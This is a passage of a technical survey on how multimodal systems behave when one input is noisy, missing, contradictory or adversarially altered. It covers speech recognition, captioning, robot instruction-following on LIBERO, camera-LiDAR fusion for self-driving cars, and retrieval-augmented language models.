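| Auto-AVSR | 49.4 | 47.7 | 82.1 | 93.6 |
| USR 2.0 | 47.4 | 28.8 | 62.4 | 104.3 |
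| Llama-AVSR | 58.8 | 34.3 | 57.8 | 90.4 |

At −5 dB, adding sound still helped all three models. At −10 dB, it made Auto-AVSR and USR 2.0 much less accurate than they were with lips alone, so these two did rely on sound too much. Auto-AVSR lost the most accuracy, which fits its constant Shapley share. Some of that loss may instead come from its use of separately trained models for lips alone and for lips with sound.

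A second speaker impaired recognition the most. The second voice is clear speech but provides evidence for the wrong words, so this case is more like a conflict between cues than random noise. Lip movements show which voice to follow, and VisualVoice, a system built to separate speakers, used them to reach an error rate of 20.7% on the clips it could process.

Razlighi and colleagues built a system that can discard the sound. It combines a lip reader, a language model and a speech generator to produce up to six reconstructions of what was said, half of them with the original sound replaced by silence. It then scores each candidate transcript y by

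e(y) = [log p(y | sound) − log p(y | silence)] + [log p(y | moving lips) − log p(y | still lips)]

Each bracket subtracts what a recogniser would predict without evidence from that channel, much as Barua and colleagues did with the prior for images and text. The sound's contribution fell from about 80 in clean clips to about 3 with babble at −20 dB. When such babble covered a whole clip, the system discarded the sound 88% of the time. Choosing a reconstruction this way gave an error rate of 23.1% across all noise conditions, compared with 26.4% for the best fixed arrangement.

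The method is less dependable when the lips are also hard to read. On clips that combined silenced words with side views, covered mouths or animated faces, it sometimes chose a transcript that repeated the lip reader's mistake. The language model can fill such gaps from context, but it may choose a plausible word that the speaker didn't use.

### Captions for sound and pictures

Audio-visual captioning systems describe a scene from its sound and images. In *Listening Without Looking*, Ishikawa, Manabe and colleagues (2025) tested one such system, LAVCap, by replacing the sound and the images in turn. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches reference captions for the same clip. The first column of scores is for LAVCap trained and tested on AudioCaps, whose captions mainly describe sounds. The second is for a version trained and tested on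 new captions that describe both sounds and images.

| Input | Captions about sound | Captions about both |
|---|---|---|
| Original sound and image | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| Black image | 0.685 | 0.018 |
| Image from another clip | 0.566 | 0.049 |
| Silence | 0.333 | 0.141 |
| Random noise as sound | 0.226 | 0.136 |
| Sound from another clip | 0.140 | 0.137 |

On AudioCaps, a black image lowered the score by 15% and silence lowered it by 59%. Ishikawa and colleagues call this a bias towards sound and suggest that it comes partly from the captions. If the task is to describe sounds, then sound is the main evidence and relying on it is reasonable. But mismatched or noisy sound lowered the score more than silence did, which is harder to justify.

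With the new captions, losing the image now lowered the score by 97%, compared with 79% for losing the sound, although Ishikawa and colleagues describe the losses as symmetric. The version that had to describe both channels was also much less robust to losing either one. Its training captions always described both the sound and the image, so it had no examples of what to write when only one was available.

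## Robots given an unreadable or contradictory instruction

A vision-language-action policy controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Developers usually start with a pretrained vision-language model and fine-tune it on demonstrations, which pair the images and instruction for a task with the movements that completed it. The policy outputs a few movements, receives new images and repeats. The images show where objects are, but the instruction should determine which task the robot performs, so it is the main evidence for that choice.

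Many tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves objects around a table. It has four suites of ten tasks each: Goal, Object, Spatial and Long. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from tiny changes in the objects' starting positions. A robot can therefore succeed by repeating familiar movements. *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) reports a 91.7% success rate without training a policy, by finding similar moments in the demonstrations and reusing their movements.

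### Swapping and degrading the instruction

Xie and Alanwar used three of the suites, which differ in how much the instruction adds to the image. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks take place in the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. In LIBERO-Object, the robot must pick up a particular grocery item, and each item appears with its own set of other objects, so the layout reveals the task. In LIBERO-Spatial, all ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where the objects start.

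The researchers set up the scene for one task and gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene. They also degraded the instruction by paraphrasing it, deleting 30% of its words, keeping only the content words, replacing its letters at random, or leaving it blank. Each episode ended when the robot completed any of the suite's tasks or ran out of time. They ran 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA.

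In LIBERO-Goal, the robot completed the instructed task in 97% of swapped episodes when the instruction was intact or paraphrased, 74% when only the content words remained, and 67% when words were missing. When the instruction was gibberish or blank, the rate fell to 10 to 13%, and the robot performed one default task, either turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it. The robot was no longer following the instruction. Each of the ten tasks is instructed equally often, so any fixed default would match the instruction in 10% of swaps.

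In LIBERO-Object, the robot completed the instructed task in at most 1% of episodes with swapped instructions and the scene's own task in 97 to 100%, even when the instruction was readable and named another object in view. Gibberish instructions made no difference either. Instructions can't be swapped in LIBERO-Spatial because its tasks share a goal, but the robot still succeeded in 61 to 64% of episodes when the instructions were unreadable. It did some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

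These results came from a separate version of OpenVLA-OFT for each suite, so the Object version might never have learned to use instructions. A single version trained on all four suites followed swapped instructions in 98% of episodes in LIBERO-Goal, so it could use instructions, but it followed them in 0% of episodes in LIBERO-Object, where the layout had always identified the task.

The instruction can't make up for poor images in the same way. Blurring the camera images in LIBERO-Goal lowered the completion rate for the instructed task from 97% to 11%, because the robot needs to see to move accurately.

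### A different pattern in π0.5

Xie and Alanwar also tested π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence. In LIBERO-Goal it behaved much like OpenVLA-OFT. It completed the instructed task in 97% of swapped episodes when given the original sentence, and in 7 to 12% when given gibberish or no instruction. In LIBERO-Object it completed the instructed task in 28% of swapped episodes, the scene's own task in 30% and neither in 42%. Unreadable instructions lowered its success rate in that suite to between 62% and 72%. Unlike OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 still used the redundant instruction, but it often failed when the instruction and layout disagreed.

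A possible reason for the failures is that π0.5 associates an object's name with the place where the object stood in training. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the instruction in LIBERO-Object scenes and recorded where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT went to the scene's usual target. In most episodes, π0.5 went to the place where the newly named object had stood in that object's own training scenes. Picking up whatever is there may complete neither the instructed task nor the scene's usual one, or it may complete the usual one if that target happens to be there. Completed tasks alone therefore don't show which cue the robot used.

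Zhang and colleagues then investigated how the instruction influences π0.5's movements. The part of the network that plans movements receives the instruction directly and also through image features that have already been combined with it, which help to locate the named object. The researchers moved the named object and blocked each route in turn. π0.5 reached the object in 29 of 200 episodes with both routes open, in none with the image route blocked, and in 64 with the direct route blocked. When the objects were in their usual places, it reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. π0.5 can therefore locate a moved object to some extent, but the direct route often sends the arm to the object's old position.

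The extent of the problem varies between studies. In a similar test on LIBERO-Object, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Encoded but Not in Control* that π0.5 completed the instructed task in 11.5% of episodes and the original task in 69.5%. The two teams may have used differently fine-tuned versions of the model. When Jiang and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real robot, the rates were 5.8% and 74.2%.

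The paper also reports that simple classifiers could identify the named object from π0.5's internal activity with near-perfect accuracy. This is weak evidence that the model understood the request, because the classifiers used activity at the positions of the instruction's words, which include the object's name.

### Why training may not require the instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain the neglect of instructions with conditional mutual information, the quantity that Ahmed and colleagues used for questions whose answers are predictable without the image. For an instruction ℓ, an image v and an action a, this quantity has an upper limit:

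I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ|v) is the uncertainty about the instruction once the image is known. In LIBERO-Goal, ten equally common instructions share the same scene, so H(ℓ|v) is ln 10, or about 2.3. In LIBERO-Object, the image identifies the instruction, so H(ℓ|v) is close to zero. The instruction then adds almost no information, and a policy can fit the demonstrations equally well without it. Lian and colleagues call this information collapse.

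A policy trained on images alone succeeded in 99.6% of LIBERO-Object episodes, slightly more than the 98.8% achieved by the same design trained with instructions. In LIBERO-Goal, the image-only policy succeeded in 9.8% of episodes, compared with 97.4% for the one trained with instructions.

Information collapse explains why a policy can ignore the instruction, but it doesn't explain why the policy follows the layout instead. In LIBERO-Object, either cue is enough to identify the task, so a policy could ignore the layout and follow the instruction. In the results for π0.5, the policy keeps using a redundant instruction, so something besides redundancy must affect which cue a policy follows.

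### The coloured tag

Xie and Alanwar tried to produce the same neglect of instructions in LIBERO-Goal by making the instruction redundant. They added coloured squares to OpenVLA's training images that identified the task as reliably as the instruction did. If redundancy alone makes a policy ignore the instruction, the robot should have followed the square when the square and the instruction conflicted.

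The policy trained with coloured squares followed the instruction rather than the square. When the two conflicted, it completed the instructed task in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a control policy trained without squares. Removing the square, or changing its colour to match the instruction, changed the results by at most 5 percentage points.

Xie and Alanwar attribute the robot's failure to use the square to modality competition, in which the instruction had a head start from OpenVLA's earlier training. They compare this to the Stroop effect, in which fluent readers are slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" printed in green, while children who can't yet read are not. Poor visibility is an unlikely explanation, because the square was 32 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image and its colour remained visible after the random cropping used in training.

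The same explanation is less convincing for LIBERO-Object, where the model relied on the layout. Xie and Alanwar argue that the vision encoder already represented the layout, but OpenVLA's pretraining had also included instructions, and they did not measure which had the larger head start. Fine-tuning for much longer, or including the squares from the beginning of pretraining, would test this explanation more directly. For now, the evidence linking redundancy to neglect comes mainly from comparing three suites that also differ in other ways.

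### Earlier reports of ignored instructions

Earlier studies had concluded more broadly that robot policies ignore language. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, such as new camera angles and reworded instructions, and reported that models "tend to ignore language instructions completely". The strongest evidence for this claim was that a blank instruction hardly changed OpenVLA-OFT's success in LIBERO-Object. But rewording the instructions lowered success by 25.3 points on average, which would not happen if the models ignored them completely.

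Fei and colleagues also write that a blank instruction clearly harmed this model only in the Long suite, whose tasks have several steps, but later results contradict this. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that OpenVLA-OFT without instructions still succeeded in 85.0% of episodes in the Long suite, but only 10.0% in LIBERO-Goal. Xie and Alanwar also read Fei and colleagues' own results as showing a large loss in LIBERO-Goal, so Fei and colleagues may have named the wrong suite in their text.

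Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction to pick up salad dressing with "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot made nearly the same movements as before. They illustrated this with a single example from LIBERO-Object, where the layout identifies the task. Their best-known result, a fall in success from above 90% to 0%, came from changing the objects' positions or the task, not from gibberish instructions.

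The table shows success rates, in percent, for policies without a useful instruction. The policy in the last row was also trained without instructions.

| Policy and input | Object | Spatial | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, no instruction (Fang and colleagues) | 98.2 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5, no instruction (Fang and colleagues) | 56.6 | 68.2 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0, no instruction (Fang and colleagues) | 26.8 | 28.0 | 15.6 | 3.4 |
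| π0.5, unrelated sentence (Jiang and colleagues) | 64.9 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 11.7 |
| Trained on images alone (Lian and colleagues) | 99.6 | 90.2 | 86.0 | 9.8 |

Every policy nearly always failed in LIBERO-Goal, so the results depend more on the suite than on any general tendency to ignore language. The low scores of π0, an earlier model in the same family as π0.5, are harder to interpret because a blank instruction is also an unfamiliar input, which alone may disrupt a policy. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified version of π0 received only a generic command such as "do something" and succeeded in 96.2% of LIBERO-Object episodes. The modification may account for some of the difference, but the result suggests that π0 may need a readable sentence more than the information in it.

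Fang and colleagues also built LIBERO-CF, a benchmark that gives robots new but feasible instructions in familiar scenes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the instructed task in 0.4% of episodes and the scene's original task in 78.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 13.2% and 60.9%. Some of the new tasks were rare or absent in training, so the robots may have lacked the necessary skills. But removing the original target from one group of scenes raised the average success of three policies from 20% to 40%, so its presence evidently caused many of the failures.

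### Strengthening the effect of the instruction

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual action guidance. At each step, the system predicts one movement from the image alone, a_image, and another from the image and instruction together, a_both. It then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_image + ω (a_both − a_image)

With ω = 1, the robot behaves as usual. For π0.5, ω is set to 1.5, which makes the instruction's effect on the movement 1.5 times as large. If the image alone suggests moving 2 cm to the right, and adding the instruction reduces this to 1 cm, the robot moves 0.5 cm to the right.

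When a separately trained policy made the image-only prediction, guidance raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7%. The rate at which it completed the scene's original task fell by much more, from 60.9% to 36.2%, so the robot often stopped doing the wrong task without doing the right one. On a real robot, guidance raised average success by 17.2 percentage points.

A simpler version, which uses π0.5 with a blank instruction for the image-only prediction, raised success on LIBERO-CF to 16.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered π0.5's success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. It also strengthens both the instruction's effect through the image and its direct effect on movement, which sends the arm to an object's old position. Their alternative strengthens only the effect through the image and suppresses the direct one. In LIBERO-Object scenes with moved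 objects, it raised success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the ordinary tasks fell only to 95.2%. On the LIBERO-CF tasks they tested, however, both methods reached about 18%.

Changing the training can also help, but randomly blanking the instruction during training lowered success. When Fang and colleagues used a policy trained this way for both predictions, success in one LIBERO-CF suite fell from 24.4% to 3.7%. Blanking the instruction trains the policy to act on the image alone, the tendency that guidance is meant to counteract. Lian and colleagues instead added a term to the training objective that rewards the policy when its internal representation of the planned action makes the instruction easier to predict. Together with a change in the network's design, this raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, a simulated environment not included in the training data. The design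 change alone raised it to 57.5%.

Lian and colleagues also recommend collecting demonstrations of different tasks in the same scene, so that the policy needs the instruction to tell them apart. Fang and colleagues tried this on a small scale with a real robot, adding up to two demonstrations of each alternative task to 20 of the main task in each scene. Without the additions, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials on four alternative tasks. With two demonstrations of each, it succeeded in 22, and guidance raised this to 30. The added demonstrations also showed the policy how to perform the alternative tasks, so better use of the instruction may account for only part of the improvement.

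## Cars whose camera or LiDAR fails, and fusion under attack on one sensor

A self-driving car has to identify the objects around it and estimate their positions and sizes. Many cars use cameras and LiDAR, which measures accurate distances to scattered points by timing the reflections of laser pulses. A camera image is detailed enough to help tell a pedestrian from a post, but it doesn't directly show distance. LiDAR points thin out with distance, so a faraway pedestrian who is still recognisable in the image may reflect only a few pulses.

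Many detectors combine the two sensors in a bird's-eye-view map, a grid of cells around the car in which each cell holds features from both sensors. LiDAR points already have 3D positions, but the network has to estimate the depth of image features before it can place them on the map. BEVFusion, a widely used design, joins the camera and LiDAR features in each cell, then uses further layers to correct small misalignments and predict a box and a class for each object (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026, *SB-BEVFusion*).

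Most of the tests below use nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras and a LiDAR. The main score is mean average precision (mAP), given here on a scale from 0 to 100. A predicted object counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of a real object of the same class on the overhead map. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the distance limits as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Average precision summarises how many predictions are correct as the detector lowers its confidence threshold to find more of the real objects, and mAP is its average over the four limits and ten object classes.

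### Losing one sensor

Losing the LiDAR usually does more harm than losing the cameras. In *MambaFusion*, Narayanan, Sai and colleagues (2026) report that their detector scores 74.9 mAP with both sensors, about 64 without the cameras (85.2% of the full score) and about 50 without the LiDAR (67.3%). They attribute the difference to LiDAR's precise geometry, which cameras can't fully replace. They trained the detector with modality dropout, so its training had already included inputs with one sensor missing.

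Detectors not trained this way can fail completely. The table shows mAP from Park and colleagues, who tested several detectors on nuScenes-R, a version of nuScenes with simulated sensor failures. DETR3D uses only cameras and CenterPoint uses only LiDAR, so each detector's score stays the same when the sensor it doesn't use fails.

| Detector | Both intact | No LiDAR | LiDAR limited to 120° | No cameras |
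|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 34.9 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 56.2 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 56.2 |
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 0.0 | 20.3 | 61.6 |
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 0.2 | 22.0 | 58.8 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 61.7 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 42.5 | 50.6 | 63.6 |

Without LiDAR, TransFusion and BEVFusion detect almost nothing even with working cameras, whereas a camera-only detector reaches 34.9 mAP. TransFusion fails because it is designed to use LiDAR to propose where objects might be and add image features afterwards. BEVFusion has no such restriction, and Essl and colleagues improved its results by training it differently. They froze the parts that process each sensor, averaged the two sets of map features instead of joining them, and retrained the later layers on a mixture of both sensors, LiDAR alone and cameras alone. The camera-only score rose from 1.1 to 20.0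 mAP, and the LiDAR-only score from 56.4 to 64.5. The camera features must therefore have contained usable information that the original later layers had not learned to use without LiDAR.

### When a damaged sensor makes fusion worse

A partly working LiDAR can also make fusion perform worse than cameras alone. When the LiDAR covered only the 120 degrees in front of the car, BEVFusion scored 22.0 mAP, while the camera-only detector DETR3D scored 34.9. Narayanan and colleagues give a similar comparison from another benchmark, nuScenes-C, where BEVFusion scored 27.2 with a reduced LiDAR view and the camera-only BEVFormer scored 41.7.

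Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repair Before You Fuse* that a damaged sensor still produces features of the expected shape, so the corrupted features pass into the fusion step. Missing LiDAR returns probably add to the problem, because in ordinary training data an area without returns often contains no object. A detector that has learned this may treat the blind part of a damaged scan as evidence of an empty road. Under the additive rule for combining evidence, a missing channel should contribute zero, but here it would count against any object the camera shows.

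A detector that combines cameras and LiDAR can also perform worse after losing its camera images than one built to use LiDAR alone. In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) report that TransFusion scored 61.6 without images, while its LiDAR-only version scored 65.1 on the same validation scenes. Sui and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on text and images.

### Reliability scores

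One remedy is to estimate how reliable each sensor is and weight its features accordingly. Sadeghian, Hooshyaripour and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection*, built a detector called ReliFusion that does this in three steps:

1. Two small networks convert the LiDAR and camera features into vectors. Training brings the vectors from undamaged pairs together and pushes those from corrupted pairs apart.
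2. A further layer turns each sensor's vector into a score between 0 and 1.
3. The fusion step multiplies each sensor's contribution by its score and adds the two.

With no LiDAR data, ReliFusion reached 24.6 mAP. Its mAP fell to 20.4 without the reliability scores, and to 5.1 without those scores and two other additions. Most of the improvement came from one of those additions, which combines information across camera views and over time. Even when it weighted the sensors by reliability, ReliFusion did worse than DETR3D, a detector built for cameras alone, which reached 34.9.

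MambaFusion makes the weights local. In each map cell, it combines the camera features Q_C and LiDAR features Q_L as

Q = (g Q_C/σ_C² + (1 − g) Q_L/σ_L²) / (g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L²)

The network estimates the variances σ_C² and σ_L², and when g = 0.5 the formula is the ideal weighting rule. The gate g shifts the balance between camera and LiDAR based on signs of reliability such as the density of LiDAR points, the agreement between camera views and the distance from the car. Narayanan and colleagues credit modality dropout for keeping the detector working when a whole sensor fails, so it's unclear how much the gate helps in that case.

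### Choosing a decoder for each object

Park and colleagues' detector, MoME, avoids blending the two sensors' data when one sensor is unusable. It starts with a fixed set of object queries, internal vectors that each stand for a possible object at a certain position. Three separate decoders can turn a query into a detection. One uses the cameras, one uses the LiDAR, and one uses both. A router chooses a decoder for each query based on the camera and LiDAR features near the query's position.

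Park and colleagues first trained the three decoders on undamaged data. They then froze the decoders and trained the router, removing the LiDAR in a third of cases and the cameras in another third. They trained it to choose the decoder for the remaining sensor, or the joint decoder when both were present.

The router is necessary because the decoders' confidence scores are not comparable. When Park and colleagues ran all three decoders and kept the most confident answers, mAP on clean data was only 33.4, compared with 71.2 for the full system. This version still had the highest ratio of mAP under failure to mAP on clean data, at 113%, because its clean score was so low. Such ratios, including the percentages for MambaFusion, can therefore mislead without the clean score.

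When a sensor was missing or limited, the router sent most queries to a decoder that didn't use it. With both sensors intact, it sent 94% of queries to the joint decoder and 6% to the camera decoder. It sent 92% to the camera decoder when the LiDAR was missing, and all of them to the LiDAR decoder when the cameras were missing. With the LiDAR limited to 120 degrees, it sent 62% to the camera decoder and 38% to the joint one. Using only the features near each query matters most in this last case, where the local router scored 50.6 mAP and a router that used the whole scene scored 25.7.

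MoME outperformed CMT, a single-decoder design also trained with missing sensors, by 4.2 points without LiDAR and 1.9 without cameras. CMT outperformed BEVFusion by 38 points without LiDAR. CMT and BEVFusion differ in more than their training, but together with the results from Essl and colleagues, these gaps suggest that training with missing sensors matters more than separate decoders.

### Routing by scene

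SARFusion uses the same three kinds of decoder but also gives its router a summary of the whole scene, which the network infers from the sensors. The router combines this summary with the features near each query. During training, the network learns to match the summary to a written description of conditions such as the weather and time of day, but it doesn't need the description afterwards.

The summary makes little difference on undamaged data, raising mAP from 70.8 to 71.1. Without the written descriptions in training, mAP was 69.6, lower than with no summary. Zhao and colleagues report that most queries go to the camera decoder when the LiDAR fails and to the LiDAR decoder when the cameras fail, but they give no mAP for either case. The best available comparison with MoME and MambaFusion is on the simulated weather in nuScenes-C.

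| Detector | Clean | Snow | Fog | Strong sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.5 | 62.8 | 54.1 | 64.4 |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.5 | 67.9 | 65.2 |
| SARFusion | 71.1 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 68.3 |
| MambaFusion | 74.9 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 68.0 |

SARFusion beats MoME by 1.3 points in snow and fog and by 3.1 in sunlight. Zhao and colleagues claim a larger lead of 7.8 points in fog, but that comparison omits MoME, and the strongest competitor in it is CMT with 61.4. Park and colleagues report 66.3 for CMT in fog, which would reduce the lead to 2.9 points. Two CMT scores, 62.6 and 66.3, appear in both papers under different weather conditions, so one paper may have mixed up its columns.

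Bad weather, unlike a broken sensor, can degrade the cameras and the LiDAR together. MoME's router still sent 99% of queries to the joint decoder in fog and 95% in snow, so switching to a single sensor can't explain much of its robustness there. MambaFusion lost more performance in snow than in most other conditions, and Narayanan and colleagues note that fusion helps less when both sensors deteriorate.

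Another approach repairs the features before fusion. Thai and colleagues left an existing detector unchanged and trained small add-on modules to correct its camera and LiDAR features. On KITTI-C, a driving benchmark with 20 kinds of damage at five strengths, the modules raised one detector's average precision for cars from 73.7 to 77.0 without lowering its score on clean data. The gain was about 20 points in both snow and rain. Adding the modules to MoME raised its average mAP under sensor failures only from 80.1 to 81.4% of its clean score. The method is not designed to compensate for a sensor that is missing entirely. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (Dong, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) instead corrects the shared map after fusion, which improved mAP in low light by 4.4%.

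### An opponent who controls one sensor

These methods work when a failing sensor looks different from a healthy one. ReliFusion computes each sensor's score from that sensor's own features, and MambaFusion's network also estimates the variances it uses. If an attacker supplies false data that look clean, the scores can stay high and the false data can keep their full weight, as they would under the ideal weighting rule. MoME's router was trained on sensors that were either intact or absent, so that training didn't teach it to avoid a sensor with plausible but false data.

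Comparing two sensors can reveal that something is wrong, but not which sensor is wrong. Suppose a self-driving car's camera detects a car 20 metres ahead and its LiDAR detects an empty road. Someone may have added a car to the image or removed one from the LiDAR data, and the disagreement would be the same either way. Working out which happened requires other information, such as a third sensor, earlier moments in the drive or knowledge of which sensor is easier to attack. The self-driving car could also slow down without deciding which sensor is right.

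Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, studied systems with three sources, one of which an opponent could alter. The opponent made small changes to the digital input, chosen to cause as much error as possible. Two intact sources did not protect ordinary fusion models. For example, a model that recognised kitchen activities from images, motion and sound named the right action in 30.2% of unaltered clips, but in none when an opponent altered any one source.

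### The odd-one-out network

Their defence adds a network that compares the features from all the sources. For k sources, it outputs k + 1 probabilities: one for each source being the odd one out, and one for all of them being consistent. The system also has k + 1 small fusion networks. Each of the first k leaves out a different source, and the last uses them all. The final features are a weighted average of their outputs,

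z = Σ_i o_i e_i

where o_i is the probability from the odd-one-out network and e_i is the output of the corresponding fusion network. If the odd-one-out network gives a probability of 0.9 that the camera is inconsistent, 90% of the weight goes to the fusion network that ignores the camera.

In each training step, Yang and colleagues used an undamaged example and then altered each source in turn. The system had to identify the altered source and still give the right answer. In both training and the main tests, they designed the alterations to fool the current version of the whole system, including its defence. The feature extractors for each source stayed fixed, so on the driving data only about 3% of the system's parameters needed training.

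They tested the defence on three datasets. EPIC-Kitchens has the kitchen clips, and CMU-MOSI has film reviews with text, video and sound, which a model has to classify as positive or negative. KITTI has driving scenes, and the model's three inputs were a camera image, a LiDAR depth map and a second depth map calculated from a pair of cameras. On KITTI the model had to draw 2D boxes around objects in the image, so the scores are not comparable with those on nuScenes. The table shows average precision for cars.

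| Method | No attack | Image attacked | LiDAR attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fusion | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Adaptive weights, trained on attacks | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
| Odd-one-out network | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Model trained without the attacked source | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

Adaptive weighting helped much less than the odd-one-out network, even though both were trained on attacks. The odd-one-out network came within 3 to 6 points of the last row, which shows roughly what is possible if the source to ignore is known. When Yang and colleagues replaced the network's output with random choices, average precision under attack fell to between 1 and 18, so the extra fusion networks alone do not provide the protection.

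The defence was less successful on the kitchen dataset, EPIC-Kitchens, where models using it got 17 to 22% of actions right under attack, compared with 22 to 26% for models trained without the attacked source. It identified the altered source 94 to 98% of the time on the driving dataset, KITTI, but only 73 to 89% of the time on EPIC-Kitchens, where it also wrongly flagged a third of unaltered inputs. Yang and colleagues explain that the sources in the driving data overlap more, which makes inconsistencies easier to detect. Sound and motion in a kitchen often carry different information even when neither has been altered.

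Although Yang and colleagues say that the defence does not noticeably reduce performance on clean data, average precision on KITTI fell by 3.0 points for cars, 1.6 for pedestrians and 2.3 for cyclists, compared with the better of two ordinary fusion methods. Accuracy rose slightly on the kitchen actions and film reviews.

The network may not rely only on disagreement between sources. It detected attacks less well when it compared their predictions instead of their internal features. Yang and colleagues suggest that the features contain useful context, but the features could also contain traces of the alteration. Training a detector on one source at a time would show how much it can detect without comparison. If the network relies on these traces, the defence may be weaker against false data that leave none.

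The defence assumes at least three sources, of which the attacker controls only one. The KITTI set-up meets this condition only for digital attacks that change one input after the sensors have recorded the scene. The camera image and the stereo depth map both depend on cameras, so a deceptive object on the road could distort both. The two distorted sources might then match each other and make the correct LiDAR data look inconsistent. A car with only cameras and LiDAR would need another independent sensor, such as the radar carried by the nuScenes cars. Yang and colleagues leave physical attacks and simultaneous attacks on several sources to future work.

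### Later defences

Later research has looked for protection that doesn't depend on identifying the false source. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes MMCert, by Wang and colleagues, as the first certified defence for models with several input channels. MMCert runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and combines the answers, a method called randomised smoothing. This allows a proof that no attack below a certain size can change the result. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, such as an attacker replacing a whole channel.

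The survey also reports that training a model against attacks on one channel can make it more vulnerable through another. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that channels differ in how easily small changes to their features mislead a model. Its training method measures how steeply the error rises when each channel's features change and penalises steep increases, so the most vulnerable channels are corrected most. The method improved robustness by 11 to 22% on three datasets. The tests did not use camera-LiDAR detectors and altered the model's internal features instead of the raw inputs, so they don't show how well the method would protect a car.

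## Language models whose documents or tools fail

Language models often answer from information they look up. In retrieval-augmented generation (retrieval for short), a search system finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. In tool use, the model writes a call, such as a database query or a request to a weather service. Other software runs it and returns a result (the payload), and the model uses the payload to answer. The passages or the payload are the primary evidence, because they can contain facts too recent or too private for the model to have learned in training.

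When its documents or tools fail, a model can abstain, answer from memory (what it learned in training), or take an answer from the nearest plausible passage. It can also invent a value, much as vision-language models invent the content of missing images. A plausible passage is nearly always available. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a search by meaning always returns its closest matches, even when nothing in its index contains the answer.

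### No relevant passage

Whether a model falls back on memory depends heavily on its instructions. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions about well-known subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, the model answered correctly in 83.7% of runs. With three true but off-topic passages and an instruction to answer only from the context, it declined every time. With passages found by a search for each question, it was right in 77.6% of runs, less often than from memory, because the search sometimes missed the relevant facts. The instruction to use only the context prevented any fallback to memory, which is useful when the model's memory may be out of date, but here it mostly suppressed correct answers.

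A model that stores facts in its own weights has no search results to show that a fact is missing. Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, tested two versions of a small model on the chat histories of 50 invented users. One version searched the history and was told to say that a subject had not come up if the passages it found were irrelevant. The other was trained further on the history. When asked about something the history did not contain, such as whether the person had ever mentioned a peanut allergy, the search version correctly said no 99.0% of the time. The trained version did so 8.7% of the time, or 53.3% when given the same instruction. But the search version answered only 35.3% of questions correctly when the fact was in the history, so its high score on missing facts probably comes partly from a general tendency to say no.

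### An insufficient passage

A passage can be relevant without containing the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "page not found" error its name. A passage that explains what the error means is relevant but doesn't name a laboratory. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can judge sufficiency without knowing the correct answer.

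In tests, models from 2024 often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when the retrieved passages were insufficient. Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without any passages, and 66.1% wrongly when the passages were insufficient. The second figure covers only the questions for which the search fell short, and those may be harder. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added context makes a model more confident.

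Abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient would be too strict, because the leading models in the same tests answered 35 to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, sometimes the passage supplied a missing piece of information, and sometimes they guessed right on a yes-or-no question. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a rating of whether the passages were sufficient with the model's own confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 10%.

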